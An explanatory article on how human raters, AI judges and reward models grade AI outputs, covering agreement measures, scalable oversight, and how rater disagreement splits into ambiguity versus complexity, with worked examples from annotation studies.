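# Ambiguous tasks, complex tasks, and the division of evaluation between people and AI

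## How people and AI systems grade AI outputs

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, write essays, computer code, medical advice and much else for which no simple answer key exists. Developers still have to grade these outputs to compare models, find where a model goes wrong, and train it. Much of training consists of generating outputs, scoring them and making the high-scoring kind more likely. People do part of this grading and AI systems do the rest. Since human time is expensive, developers have to choose which outputs people should look at. One proposal divides the work by the kind of difficulty, with people grading where the information is unreliable, insufficient or contested, and AI grading where there is simply a lot of it.

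### Human raters, AI judges and reward models

A human rater is a person who scores, labels or compares outputs. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) collects 20 sets of human ratings. In one, non-experts rated from 1 to 5 how plausibly a line belonged to a telephone conversation. In another, experts scored translations from 0 to 100. On the website Chatbot Arena, ordinary users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, in which people from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional. Each comparison took them over an hour on average.

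An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade AI outputs. The common name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They saw two advantages in AI judges, which can grade in bulk and explain each grade in writing. AI judges also cost less. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that a thousand evaluations cost upwards of $1,000 and take several days with human graders, compared with $10 to $50 and a few hours with an AI judge. These figures are rough ranges from earlier work.

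A reward model gives an output a single number and no explanation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how reward models are used in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns from their choices to predict which output a person would prefer. The developer then trains a language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from where it started. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that a reward model scores one response at a time, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

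Developers also use these scores outside that training loop. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes developers who sample many answers from a model, rank them with a reward model and use the best for further training. Others leave the model unchanged and have the system draft several replies, then show the user the one with the highest score. In each of these uses, a few thousand human comparisons may determine millions of grades that no person sees, so a mistake the reward model has learned can recur at the same scale.

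### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

Graders usually either check a single output against a list of criteria or compare two outputs.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response. If a tenant asks for a summary of a lease in under 100 words, the rubric might have four criteria: the summary gives the monthly rent, gives the notice period, stays under 100 words, and contains nothing that isn't in the lease. If an AI judge passes a summary on everything except the word limit, the summary scores three out of four, or 0.75. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses this score, the share of equally weighted criteria that a response satisfies, as the reward in training. Other schemes give criteria different weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers questions in medicine and science, a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and marks each one as essential,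 important, optional or a pitfall. Older rubrics often ask for a rating from 1 to 5 on each criterion instead of a pass or a fail.

Zheng and colleagues give an example of pairwise comparison. Two chatbots had answered a question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and the user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeated, in slightly different words, that the money supply would increase. The other explained possible effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the AI judge, preferred the second reply and wrote that the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples.

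Zheng and colleagues list drawbacks of both methods. When answers are compared in pairs, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairings. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences between two good answers, and they tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model. The AI judges of 2023 often favoured whichever answer came first, so the researchers asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in both orders, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Where a correct solution existed, they could also show it to the judge before it graded. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, human raters usually agree with one another more when they compare answers than when they score them, because choosing between two answers is easier than placing one on a scale.

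### Measuring agreement

Researchers test an AI judge by comparing its grades with reference labels, usually human ratings, often pooled from several people. The results depend heavily on how the researchers measure agreement.

Percent agreement is the simplest count. Say a person and an AI judge each sort 100 chatbot answers into safe and unsafe:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: safe** | 84 | 6 |
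| **Person: unsafe** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88% of the 100 answers, calling 84 safe and 4 unsafe. But each calls 90 of the answers safe. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on "safe" about 81 times and on "unsafe" about once, or 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The correction can reverse a ranking. A judge that labeled every answer "safe" without reading it would agree with the person 90% of the time, more often than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be 0.

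Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and is 0.34 for these labels. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for realistic rating projects because it handles more than two raters and missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 1 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) notes that percent agreement and ordinary kappa ignore this difference.

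Raw agreement is often much higher than agreement corrected for chance, which kappa measures. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of AI on legal tasks, an AI judge applied the same rubrics as three legal experts and matched them on 79% of items, but kappa was only 0.59. That is at the bottom of the range in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review that found kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 between AI judges and human experts across ten studies. A common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 0.60, and stricter authors want 0.80. In a more extreme case, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three AI judges that answered "false" almost every time in one category. They agreed often, but their kappa was low because they did not make exceptions for the same answers.

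However, kappa and alpha can both be low when one label dominates, even if the judges agree on nearly every item. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percent agreement alongside them.

Correlation suits graded scores, where exact matches matter less than whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. If a person gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and an AI judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their percent agreement is zero but their correlation is 1. The judge is harsher but ranks the essays in the same order. For graded ratings, Bavaresco and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank order, and for categories they use kappa.

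The correlation between the same AI judge and human raters can differ widely between tasks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings with the average of three human raters. The correlation was 0.58 for generated images, which the raters could compare with a clear target, and 0.16 for invented acronyms, which they rated by how funny they personally found them. The study adds that nobody can reasonably expect a judge to agree with the raters more than the raters agree with each other.

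An AI grader's agreement with people should therefore be read alongside people's agreement with one another, which GDPval also reports. Patwardhan and colleagues score each comparison as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and define agreement as 1 minus the distance between two graders' scores, so a tie against a win earns half credit. Their AI grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would reach 50%, so both figures show a lot of disagreement. The five-point gap between the two figures is a much fairer measure of the AI grader's shortfall than its 34-point gap from perfect agreement.

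### Scalable oversight

Human grades lose their value as a reference when people can no longer tell good work from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable AI, gives the hypothetical example of a person rating a move by AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go. The person cannot tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder.

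Scalable oversight is the search for ways to use AI to help people supervise work of this sort. Shah and colleagues, who prefer the term amplified oversight, want the grade to be as good as one from a person who understood every reason behind the output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. In one method they describe, two copies of a model each earn reward for pointing out flaws in the other's work to a human judge, which should expose errors too subtle for the judge to notice unaided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines another method, which breaks a task into smaller parts that people can check and combines their verdicts into a grade for the whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also counts process-based supervision as scalable oversight. This method rewards correct steps of reasoning and not only a correct final answer.

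These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts in particular whether they will work on loosely defined research tasks. Contests between models and splitting tasks into parts both reduce how much a person has to take in or find alone. They seem suited to work where an answer exists but is hard to find. It is less clear how they help when there isn't enough evidence or people disagree about which standard to apply.

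### The allocation hypothesis

The idea that these two situations call for different graders comes from management research and is older than AI judges. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, Jarrahi (2018) considered how people and AI could share decisions inside organisations, and identified complexity, uncertainty and equivocality as three things that make such decisions hard. AI would help most with complexity because it can process more information, while people would keep their advantage under uncertainty and equivocality because their approach is more holistic and intuitive.

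*An Unexpected Colleague* (2024), a UNC Endeavors profile of Jarrahi, explains the terms. Complexity means many variables. Uncertainty means many alternatives with outcomes that nobody can foresee, as when a company chooses between a small investor who offers freedom and a large one who offers money with conditions. Equivocality means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on what to do, so someone has to negotiate and build consensus. In Jarrahi's view, the human role is beyond question, especially in equivocal situations.

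Jarrahi argues in the article that AI should augment human contributions, not replace them, and did not propose sending some decisions to machines and others to people. According to the profile, both have a role in all three situations. For example, people choose which data the AI should process in a complex case, and AI can analyse the parties' opinions in an equivocal one. Jarrahi also warns against choosing between people and AI in a later essay, *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*. The framework is about business decisions, not about grading a model's answers.

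The allocation hypothesis carries the idea over to grading and makes it sharper. It holds that AI should judge complex items, which have a settled answer that takes much reading, many steps or expert knowledge to reach, and that people should judge ambiguous items, on which competent raters with enough time could still defensibly differ. It breaks down into three claims that evidence can support or undermine:

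1. AI judges and reward models fail more on ambiguous items than on items that are only complex.
2. Information load alone, such as the length of a document or the number of steps in an argument, predicts their failures only weakly.
3. Human ratings add the most signal on ambiguous items.

Testing the first claim requires items sorted separately by ambiguity and complexity, and a fair way to decide when a judge has failed on an item with no settled answer. To test the second, an experimenter can lengthen the material or add steps while keeping the answer equally clear, then check whether the judge makes more errors. Testing the third requires comparing final grades with and without the human rating. The third claim does not follow from the first, because people may also fail on an item that an AI judge fails on, in which case a human rating adds cost without improving the grade.

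## What makes a task ambiguous and what makes it complex

Testing the allocation hypothesis requires definitions precise enough to sort individual items. Everyday usage is little help because a person who is unsure how to grade an answer may call the task ambiguous, complex or just hard, and mean much the same thing.

### Where ambiguity comes from

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg set out an influential account of ambiguity with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but those same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because if red is more likely than black, then red or yellow must also be more likely than black or yellow.

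Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond both to likelihood and to how far they trust the information behind their estimate of it. He used the term ambiguity for this second factor and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. Someone with a lot of information may still face high ambiguity if the sources are unreliable or contradict one another, so ambiguity and information load can vary separately.

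The urn illustrates only the ambiguity that comes from missing evidence. It holds a definite number of black balls, and anyone allowed to look inside could count them. Some items would stay ambiguous even if the rater knew every fact, because the instructions or the standard allows more than one answer.

Missing or unreliable evidence is the source of ambiguity most like Ellsberg's urn. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli et al., 2023) gives the example of a tweet that announces "a farce in three parts" and stops there. Nobody can tell from this whether the author went on to insult someone. A rater judging medical advice has the same problem when the user never mentioned the patient's age.

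Sources can also conflict. Suppose an AI summary of a flood reports 40 deaths, which matches the government's count, but local hospitals counted 65. The rater could check the summary against either count if it were the only one, but with both has to decide which to trust. The material may give no basis for that decision.

Instructions can also make a task ambiguous. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) distinguish two faults. Ambiguous instructions, in their narrower use of the word, do not give enough information to identify one reading, while vague instructions do not show where to draw the line. Their example asks whether the remark "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think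 of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Even raters who share a reading could disagree because the instructions are vague about how much mockery makes a remark derogatory. When Guerdan and colleagues score a model, they accept any answer that fits a reasonable reading.

Finally, raters may understand the item and the instructions in the same way but apply different values or tastes. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit that six people checked for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three formed a control group. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. The groups may have held different standards, or the immigrants may have recognised hostility that the control group missed. In the second case, the immigrants were better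 informed and the tweets were not ambiguous.

The remedy depends on what makes the task ambiguous. A developer can look for missing evidence, investigate which source is more reliable, or rewrite the instructions. None of these steps settles a conflict of values, which requires someone to decide whose judgement should count.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) attributes ambiguity to the interaction between an item and the guidelines for rating it, rather than to the item alone. The question "Is there a dog in this image?" is ambiguous when the image shows a wolf, a toy or a wax model, because the answer depends on what the labels are for. A maker of self-driving cars cares about animals to avoid, while an online shop may want toys included. Once the developer has explained which purpose applies, the wax model is easy to label.

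Developers therefore partly choose how much ambiguity their data will contain. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) urges dataset makers to decide openly whether to encourage or discourage raters' own opinions. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate a drawback of strict rules with a hypothetical instruction to mark a comment as derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed dictionary. Every comment then has one correct label, but if the dictionary is poor, the labels won't reliably show which comments are in fact derogatory.

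### Where complexity comes from

Management researchers have tried for decades to define what makes a task complex. *Task complexity*, a theoretical model published by Wood in 1986, describes any task by its products, the acts it requires, and the information cues a person must attend to. Component complexity grows with the number of different acts and cues. Coordinative complexity depends on how they relate, for example whether one act has to come before another. Dynamic complexity arises when these relations change while the person is working.

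For grading, the demands on the rater divide fairly naturally into length, constraints, reasoning steps and expertise.

Length is the easiest sign of complexity to measure and probably the most misleading. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (2017) ties complexity to the number of information cues that a person must process in parallel. By that measure, a 300-page contract is simple for a rater who needs one date and can find it in the index. It becomes complex when the rater must interpret a clause that depends on a definition on page 4, an exception on page 120 and an amendment at the end.

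Constraints can make even a short task complex. A weekly meal plan might have to stay under a budget, avoid two allergens, provide enough protein and use up what is already in the fridge. Each condition is easy to check, but changing a meal to meet one condition can violate another.

Each additional reasoning step gives a rater another chance to make a mistake. A 40-step proof is either valid or not, but if a rater judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 40 judgements will be right only about 67% of the time.

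Expertise is different because it depends on who is judging. A pharmacist may see at once that two drugs are dangerous together, while a layperson would need an afternoon of reading to reach the same answer. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* therefore attributes complexity to the person, the task and the situation together. Both judges face the same item with the same settled answer, but its difficulty, meaning how often a given judge errs on it, is much higher for the layperson.

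The definition of a complex item used here, which requires a settled answer, is narrower than some older ones. In his 1988 review of task complexity, Campbell also counted uncertain links between actions and results, and conflicts between desired outcomes, as sources of complexity. Under the definitions used here, both tend to make a task ambiguous. So if a study finds that AI does poorly on "complex" tasks in Campbell's sense, it may be the ambiguous tasks that AI does poorly on.

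The organisation theorists Daft and Lengel made a distinction closer to the one needed here, between uncertainty, a lack of information, and equivocality, the existence of several conflicting interpretations. More data can reduce uncertainty, but people facing equivocality first have to agree on what the question is. Jarrahi's framework uses the same two terms. Both conditions count as ambiguity here, which is different from having a lot to read. Equivocality mainly covers unclear instructions and contested values.

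### The expert test

Pradhan and colleagues distinguish difficult items, which a sufficiently expert rater can handle, from ambiguous items, where even an expert would not know what to do.

The expert in the test should have as much time as the problem takes, but only the evidence and instructions that come with the item. The extra time matters because a task can be extremely hard without being ambiguous. For example, there may be no expert who can say whether an open mathematical conjecture is true, but mathematicians know what would count as a proof, and the axioms may already contain everything needed to find one.

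A graduate physics question is normally considered complex. Specialists who work through it should reach the same answer, and a specialist who gets a different one can find the mistake. But if the question doesn't specify whether to ignore friction, a specialist will see two correct answers and ask which one the examiner wants.

Whether a question about a clause in a 300-page contract is complex or ambiguous depends on what the rater has to decide. How many days' notice the tenant must give is a complex question if the answer depends on several scattered provisions. Whether the landlord made "reasonable efforts" to repair the roof can be ambiguous, because lawyers who have read every page may still disagree.

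A reply to a grieving user might be three sentences long, so there is almost nothing to process. A bereavement counsellor could rule out replies that are cold or presumptuous, but could still defend both a brief condolence and a longer message with practical advice, so expertise narrows the range of good answers here without reducing it to one.

Many ambiguous questions can yield grading tasks with clear answers. For example, ancient writers disagree about whether Nero had Rome burned, and a historian who knows all the surviving accounts may still be unable to settle the question. But if a rater only has to judge whether a chatbot described the state of the evidence accurately, historians can agree that a reply presenting Nero's guilt as established fact is wrong.

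A long report built on conflicting sources is both complex and ambiguous to evaluate, because the rater has to read a great deal and may still find that the sources support more than one conclusion.

| | Little work to judge | Much work to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled answer** | Whether a reply names the right capital of Peru | A graduate physics question; a notice period spread over a 300-page contract |
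| **No settled answer** | Which of two decent replies to a grieving user is better | A long report built on conflicting sources |

By definition, an item is complex only if it has a settled answer that takes much work to reach. The long report is ambiguous and has a heavy information load, and it is unclear how the allocation hypothesis applies to it. A developer could split the work by asking one grader whether the report quotes each source correctly and another whether it relies on the right sources. The first question has a settled answer even if the second does not.

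Mitts (2026) proposes a rival distinction, between evaluation as measurement and evaluation as understanding, which need not match the one between complex and ambiguous items. Checking a long proof may take deep understanding even when the answer is settled. A joke may have no settled grade, but a survey can still measure quite precisely how many people find it offensive.

One objection to any such line is that a rubric can break every evaluation into small measurements. A rubric for the reply to the grieving user might award points for expressing sympathy, avoiding clichés and staying brief, each of which a grader could easily check. But someone still has to choose the criteria and decide whether warmth matters more than brevity. Competent people would choose differently, so the ambiguity has moved from grading the reply to writing the rubric.

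### Disagreement and its causes

Researchers looking for ambiguous items often start with the items on which raters disagree, because disagreement is easy to compute, but it is also easy to misinterpret. Leonardelli and colleagues, reporting on a competition to predict ratings of offensive and hateful language, describe items on which 40% to 60% of raters chose the same label as highly uncertain, or "difficult". The best systems' labels differed from the majority's on 46% of these items, and these differences were counted as errors. But if three of five people call a tweet offensive and a system sides with the other two, the system has made an error only if the majority was right, and on a matter of values there may be no fact about who is right.

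*Consistency is Key* (2023) distinguishes disagreement that reflects genuine differences of belief or perspective from disagreement caused by difficulty, ambiguity or error. Any of these can produce the same three-to-two vote.

Sandri and colleagues tried to recover the causes after the fact. They took 2,574 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and at least one had dissented. A trained linguist then assigned each tweet a main reason for the disagreement:

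| Main reason | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as political views or tolerance of swearing | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity in the text, such as sarcasm or wordplay | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Careless rating | 12 | 0.5% |

If these shares are roughly right, developers who treat disagreement as carelessness are discarding a lot of real information. But carelessness probably causes a larger share of disagreement in crowd work generally, because strict quality control had already removed many unreliable workers from this dataset and its makers had looked for tweets likely to cause disagreement.

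The other shares are less certain than they look. A second linguist coded 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists' agreement about why raters had disagreed reached a kappa of only 0.59. About 40% of the tweets received more than one reason, but the table counts only the first. No one had asked the original raters what they were thinking. The first linguist inferred personal bias largely from the topic, since divisive subjects make it likely, and this may have inflated the share for subjectivity.

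The scheme also has no category for difficulty. Some tweets coded as ambiguous made ironic claims that a reader needs knowledge of current events to understand, such as that George Floyd had "cured Covid-19". A rater who missed the irony made a mistake that a better-informed rater would have corrected. Short tweets are also poor material for studying complexity. Sandri and colleagues note that in another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement more often came from underspecified word meanings. Their percentages should not be assumed to hold for the grading of code or long reports.

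Researchers can measure difficulty separately from agreement among workers when experts have supplied reference labels. Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, used summaries of medical trials in which crowd workers had marked the words describing the patients, treatments and outcomes. They defined a sentence as difficult if the workers' marks differed from the reference marks. The correlation between this difficulty score and how much the workers agreed with each other was 0.34 for patients, 0.30 for treatments and 0.31 for outcomes, so either measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

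A weak correlation would make sense if crowd workers often make the same mistake. For example, they may all overlook an abbreviation that a doctor would recognise, and so agree on a wrong answer. But the measured correlation may also be somewhat too low, because the reference marks for this comparison came from a trained model rather than experts. Difficulty scores based on the model correlated only 0.57 to 0.71 with scores based on experts, and errors in the model's marks would tend to lower the correlation with agreement.

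A further experiment suggests that the difference is real and useful. Yang and colleagues measured the trained system by its F1 score, which combines the share of its marks that were right with the share of the correct marks that it found. When they weighted training sentences by predicted agreement, the score rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points out of 100. When they weighted by predicted difficulty, it rose by 2.8 to 4.8 points.

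*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) went further and removed the suspected cause. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. In one pair, the first sentence is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the second denies that a car hit the cat. The first leaves the second open if the speaker is worried, but makes it false if the speaker is politely breaking bad news. Seven of nine crowd workers chose "open" and two chose "false". A majority vote would have made this look like a fairly clear case with two careless raters.

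The researchers then replaced the ambiguous sentence with versions that spelled out each reading. All nine workers said "open" for the worried speaker, and all nine said "false" for the bearer of bad news. Across the ambiguous examples, kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Here ambiguity explained most of the disagreement, and the workers had mostly been capable of the task.

This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the cause and observed the effect. But they had chosen examples that were ambiguous, often starting from items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The result therefore shows that unclear wording can produce a large share of disagreement, but not how often it does so in ordinary grading data. Rewriting a sentence also cannot resolve a dispute over values.

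### Two items that both split 60/40

How many ratings to collect depends on why raters disagree. Suppose, for example, that a large pool of raters splits 60/40 on each of two yes-or-no items.

One item is complex and asks whether a contract permits subletting. One rater in five works out the correct answer. The others get lost and guess, and half of them guess right, so 60% of raters answer correctly (20% plus half of 80%). The other item asks whether a joke about a politician is acceptable. 60% of raters firmly believe that it is, and 40% firmly believe that it isn't.

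The developer now draws 25 raters at random for each item and takes the majority answer. On the contract, the majority is right if at least 13 of the 25 are right. The probability is

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to 25,

which comes to about 0.85. With 101 raters it rises to about 0.98. This is the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem: a large enough group of mediocre but independent judges becomes a very good judge, provided that each is right more than half the time.

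The arithmetic for the joke is exactly the same, which makes the two cases easy to confuse. A majority of 25 raters will approve the joke about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Here, these figures give the chance that a new panel drawn from the same pool would reach the same verdict, not the chance that the verdict is correct. More ratings give the developer a better estimate of how opinion is split, but they don't bring anyone closer to a correct answer about the joke. With 25 raters the standard error of the estimated share is about 10 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 5. That extra precision may be worth paying for if the developer needs to know how the public is divided.

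Even on the contract, the gain from pooling depends on assumptions that may fail. Pradhan and colleagues point out that pooling removes independent errors but can amplify a bias that the raters share. If a misleading heading causes 60% of raters to give the wrong answer, the majority of 25 will be right only about 15% of the time, and adding raters lowers that chance further. *Cicero* (2019), which tested live discussion between crowd workers, notes that pooling often fails on the hardest problems for this reason. The developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether the 60% or the 40% are right.

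Buying more ratings is therefore a poor first response when raters disagree. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, which discusses sorting tweets by sentiment, similarly suggests checking which tweets are inherently ambiguous before potentially wasting workers' effort on them.

### Telling the two apart in practice

A developer can learn more by changing the conditions under which people rate an item and seeing whether the split moves.

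Giving raters more time may help show whether their disagreement comes from difficulty or ambiguity. Raters who skimmed the contract may agree once they have read it properly, while those who disagree about the joke probably won't. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers reconsider disputed items, and one worker reported realising only on rereading that a whole product review was a joke. But extra time does little for raters who lack the necessary knowledge, so any disagreement that remains may still come from difficulty.

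More evidence should help when the item lacks context. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Each rater gave the range of scores they would accept instead of a single score. If two raters both give a comment a range of 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, each is unsure but they do not conflict. If one answers 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.6 to 0.8, each is fairly sure but they disagree.

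Chen and Zhang measured individual uncertainty, which they call ambiguity, by the average width of the ranges. It is 0.6 for the first pair of raters and 0.2 for the second. To measure disagreement, they took the share of each rater's range that overlapped with the other's and subtracted the overlap expected by chance, which equals the width of the other range. Without this subtraction, unsure raters would seem to agree because wide ranges overlap more. The result is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the first pair and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for the second. Chen and Zhang then reversed the sign so that higher numbers mean more disagreement.

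The two measures responded to different treatments. Showing raters context, such as the comment that a toxic remark was replying to, narrowed the ranges on the most uncertain tenth of items by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. But providing context for every item increased disagreement by 2% for word pairs and 4% for comments. A rater who understands a comment better may also become more certain of a view that others reject. In another condition, small groups discussed disputed items and wrote guidelines for later raters. On the items with the most disagreement, these guidelines reduced it by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments.

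These results support treating the causes separately, but the evidence is thin. Each task had only 50 items, so the most uncertain tenth was five items, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement. Narrower ranges also do not always mean better answers. When a word had several meanings, Chen and Zhang picked one at random and showed raters a sentence using the word in that sense. For the pair "tiger" and "feline", the sentence was about someone who is a tiger on the tennis court. That may make the pair easier to rate, but only by replacing the original question with a more specific one.

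Clearer instructions work in a similar way. Pradhan and colleagues asked crowd workers to find images the instructions did not clearly cover, such as a borderline kind of dog. The person who had commissioned the labels then decided how to label some of these images and added them to the instructions as examples. This improved accuracy in six image-labelling tasks, and the borderline examples helped more than randomly chosen ones. If such a decision ends a disagreement between raters, unclear instructions were probably the cause. The method reveals less about differences in values, because raters can learn to apply a rule they think is wrong.

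Comparing experts with non-experts is the most direct way to separate ambiguity from complexity. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agreement among medical experts was 0.74 for patients, 0.68 for treatments and 0.57 for outcomes, compared with 0.52, 0.43 and 0.41 among crowd workers. Much of the crowd workers' disagreement therefore came from missing knowledge. The experts' remaining disagreement could mean that some sentences have no single correct marking, or that they are hard even for doctors. GDPval's experts also often disagreed about work from their own professions.

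Agreement among experts can also mislead. People with the same training may share a convention or a blind spot, so a contested item can look settled because they all agree on it. In matters of taste, it is often unclear who the experts are.

Asking the same person to rate an item twice helps to identify firm opinions. *Consistency is Key* recommends measuring how much raters agree with themselves as well as with each other. In the 60/40 example, a person with a firm view of the joke should give the same answer both times. On the contract, the one rater in five who knows the answer repeats it, and the guessers match their earlier answer half the time. Only about 60% of raters would therefore be consistent. The method fails when a rater makes the same mistake twice or remembers the first answer. It also does not distinguish a complex item from one with too little evidence, since people may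 guess on both.

Developers can also ask each rater for every answer a reasonable person could defend. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 93.7% of workers on average accepted all the true readings of an ambiguous sentence, so one person can often recognise an ambiguity that would otherwise show up only as disagreement between raters. However, workers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, near-paraphrases that often changed the meaning slightly. Some raters will approve almost anything that sounds plausible. A person who doesn't know the answer to a complex item may call both options defensible, and a person with strong views on a contested item may accept only their own answer.

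Discussion lets raters compare reasons, so it might directly reveal why they disagree. Schaekermann and colleagues put workers into groups of up to three to discuss whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Afterwards, each worker could choose either label or call the case irresolvable. The sarcasm task was more subjective and produced more initial disagreement, but the reasons workers gave significantly predicted whether a group would settle a case, while the type of task did not. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. The same comparison gave a little under a quarter for fuzzy definitions and for contradictory evidence.

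This fits the distinction between ambiguous and complex items, and suggests that the distinction applies more to individual items than to whole tasks. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so a group that had failed to agree may have called the case subjective to explain the failure. Groups were also more likely to agree when some members wrote much more than others, perhaps because those members had better arguments, or just because the others gave in.

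## Scoring an AI judge when human raters disagree

Researchers who test whether AI judges fail more on ambiguous items have to count failures. A judge that disagrees with a correct reference label on a complex item has made a mistake, but on an ambiguous item it may have chosen another defensible answer, which is still scored as a failure.

Human disagreement can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, tested Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs with the same three possible answers as AmbiEnt: true, false or open. Five people had labelled each pair. The researchers ran the model 20 times per pair, took its most common answer, and sorted the pairs by how many people had agreed. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha:

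| People who gave the most common label | Share of pairs | Agreement among people | Agreement between AI and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In the last column, the AI judge's agreement with the majority falls from 0.83 to 0.37 on disputed pairs, so it seems to fail on them. But on those pairs it also seems to do better than people, who score 0.04 to its 0.37.

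Neither conclusion is reliable. The raters had to give one answer even if they thought two were valid. The human column compares individuals with each other, while the AI column compares two majority votes. The pairs were also sorted into rows by how much the raters disagreed, which guarantees a perfect human score in the top row and a poor one in the third.

### Response sets

A rater who finds a comment toxic on one reading and harmless on another normally has to pick one label, and the data don't record the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be only yes, only no, or both.

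Suppose that 20% of raters would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 50% would accept only "not toxic", and 30% would accept both. If the raters must choose one, the result depends on which label the last group picks. If half of them pick "toxic", the forced-choice result is 35% toxic (20% plus 15%) and 65% not toxic. In the response sets, 50% of raters accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic", which adds up to more than 100% because 30% accept both.

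Guerdan and colleagues use a translation matrix to describe how response sets become forced choices. For each response set, the matrix gives the probability that a rater with that set chooses each answer. In the example, a rater who accepts both answers chooses each with probability 0.5.

Nobody can reverse this step from the forced choices alone. The 35% could also come from a group in which 35% accept only "toxic" and 65% accept only "not toxic", and infinitely many other mixtures would fit too. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets are recoverable only if the task has a separate option for each possible set. In a toxicity task, adding a "maybe" option would be enough if raters were told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

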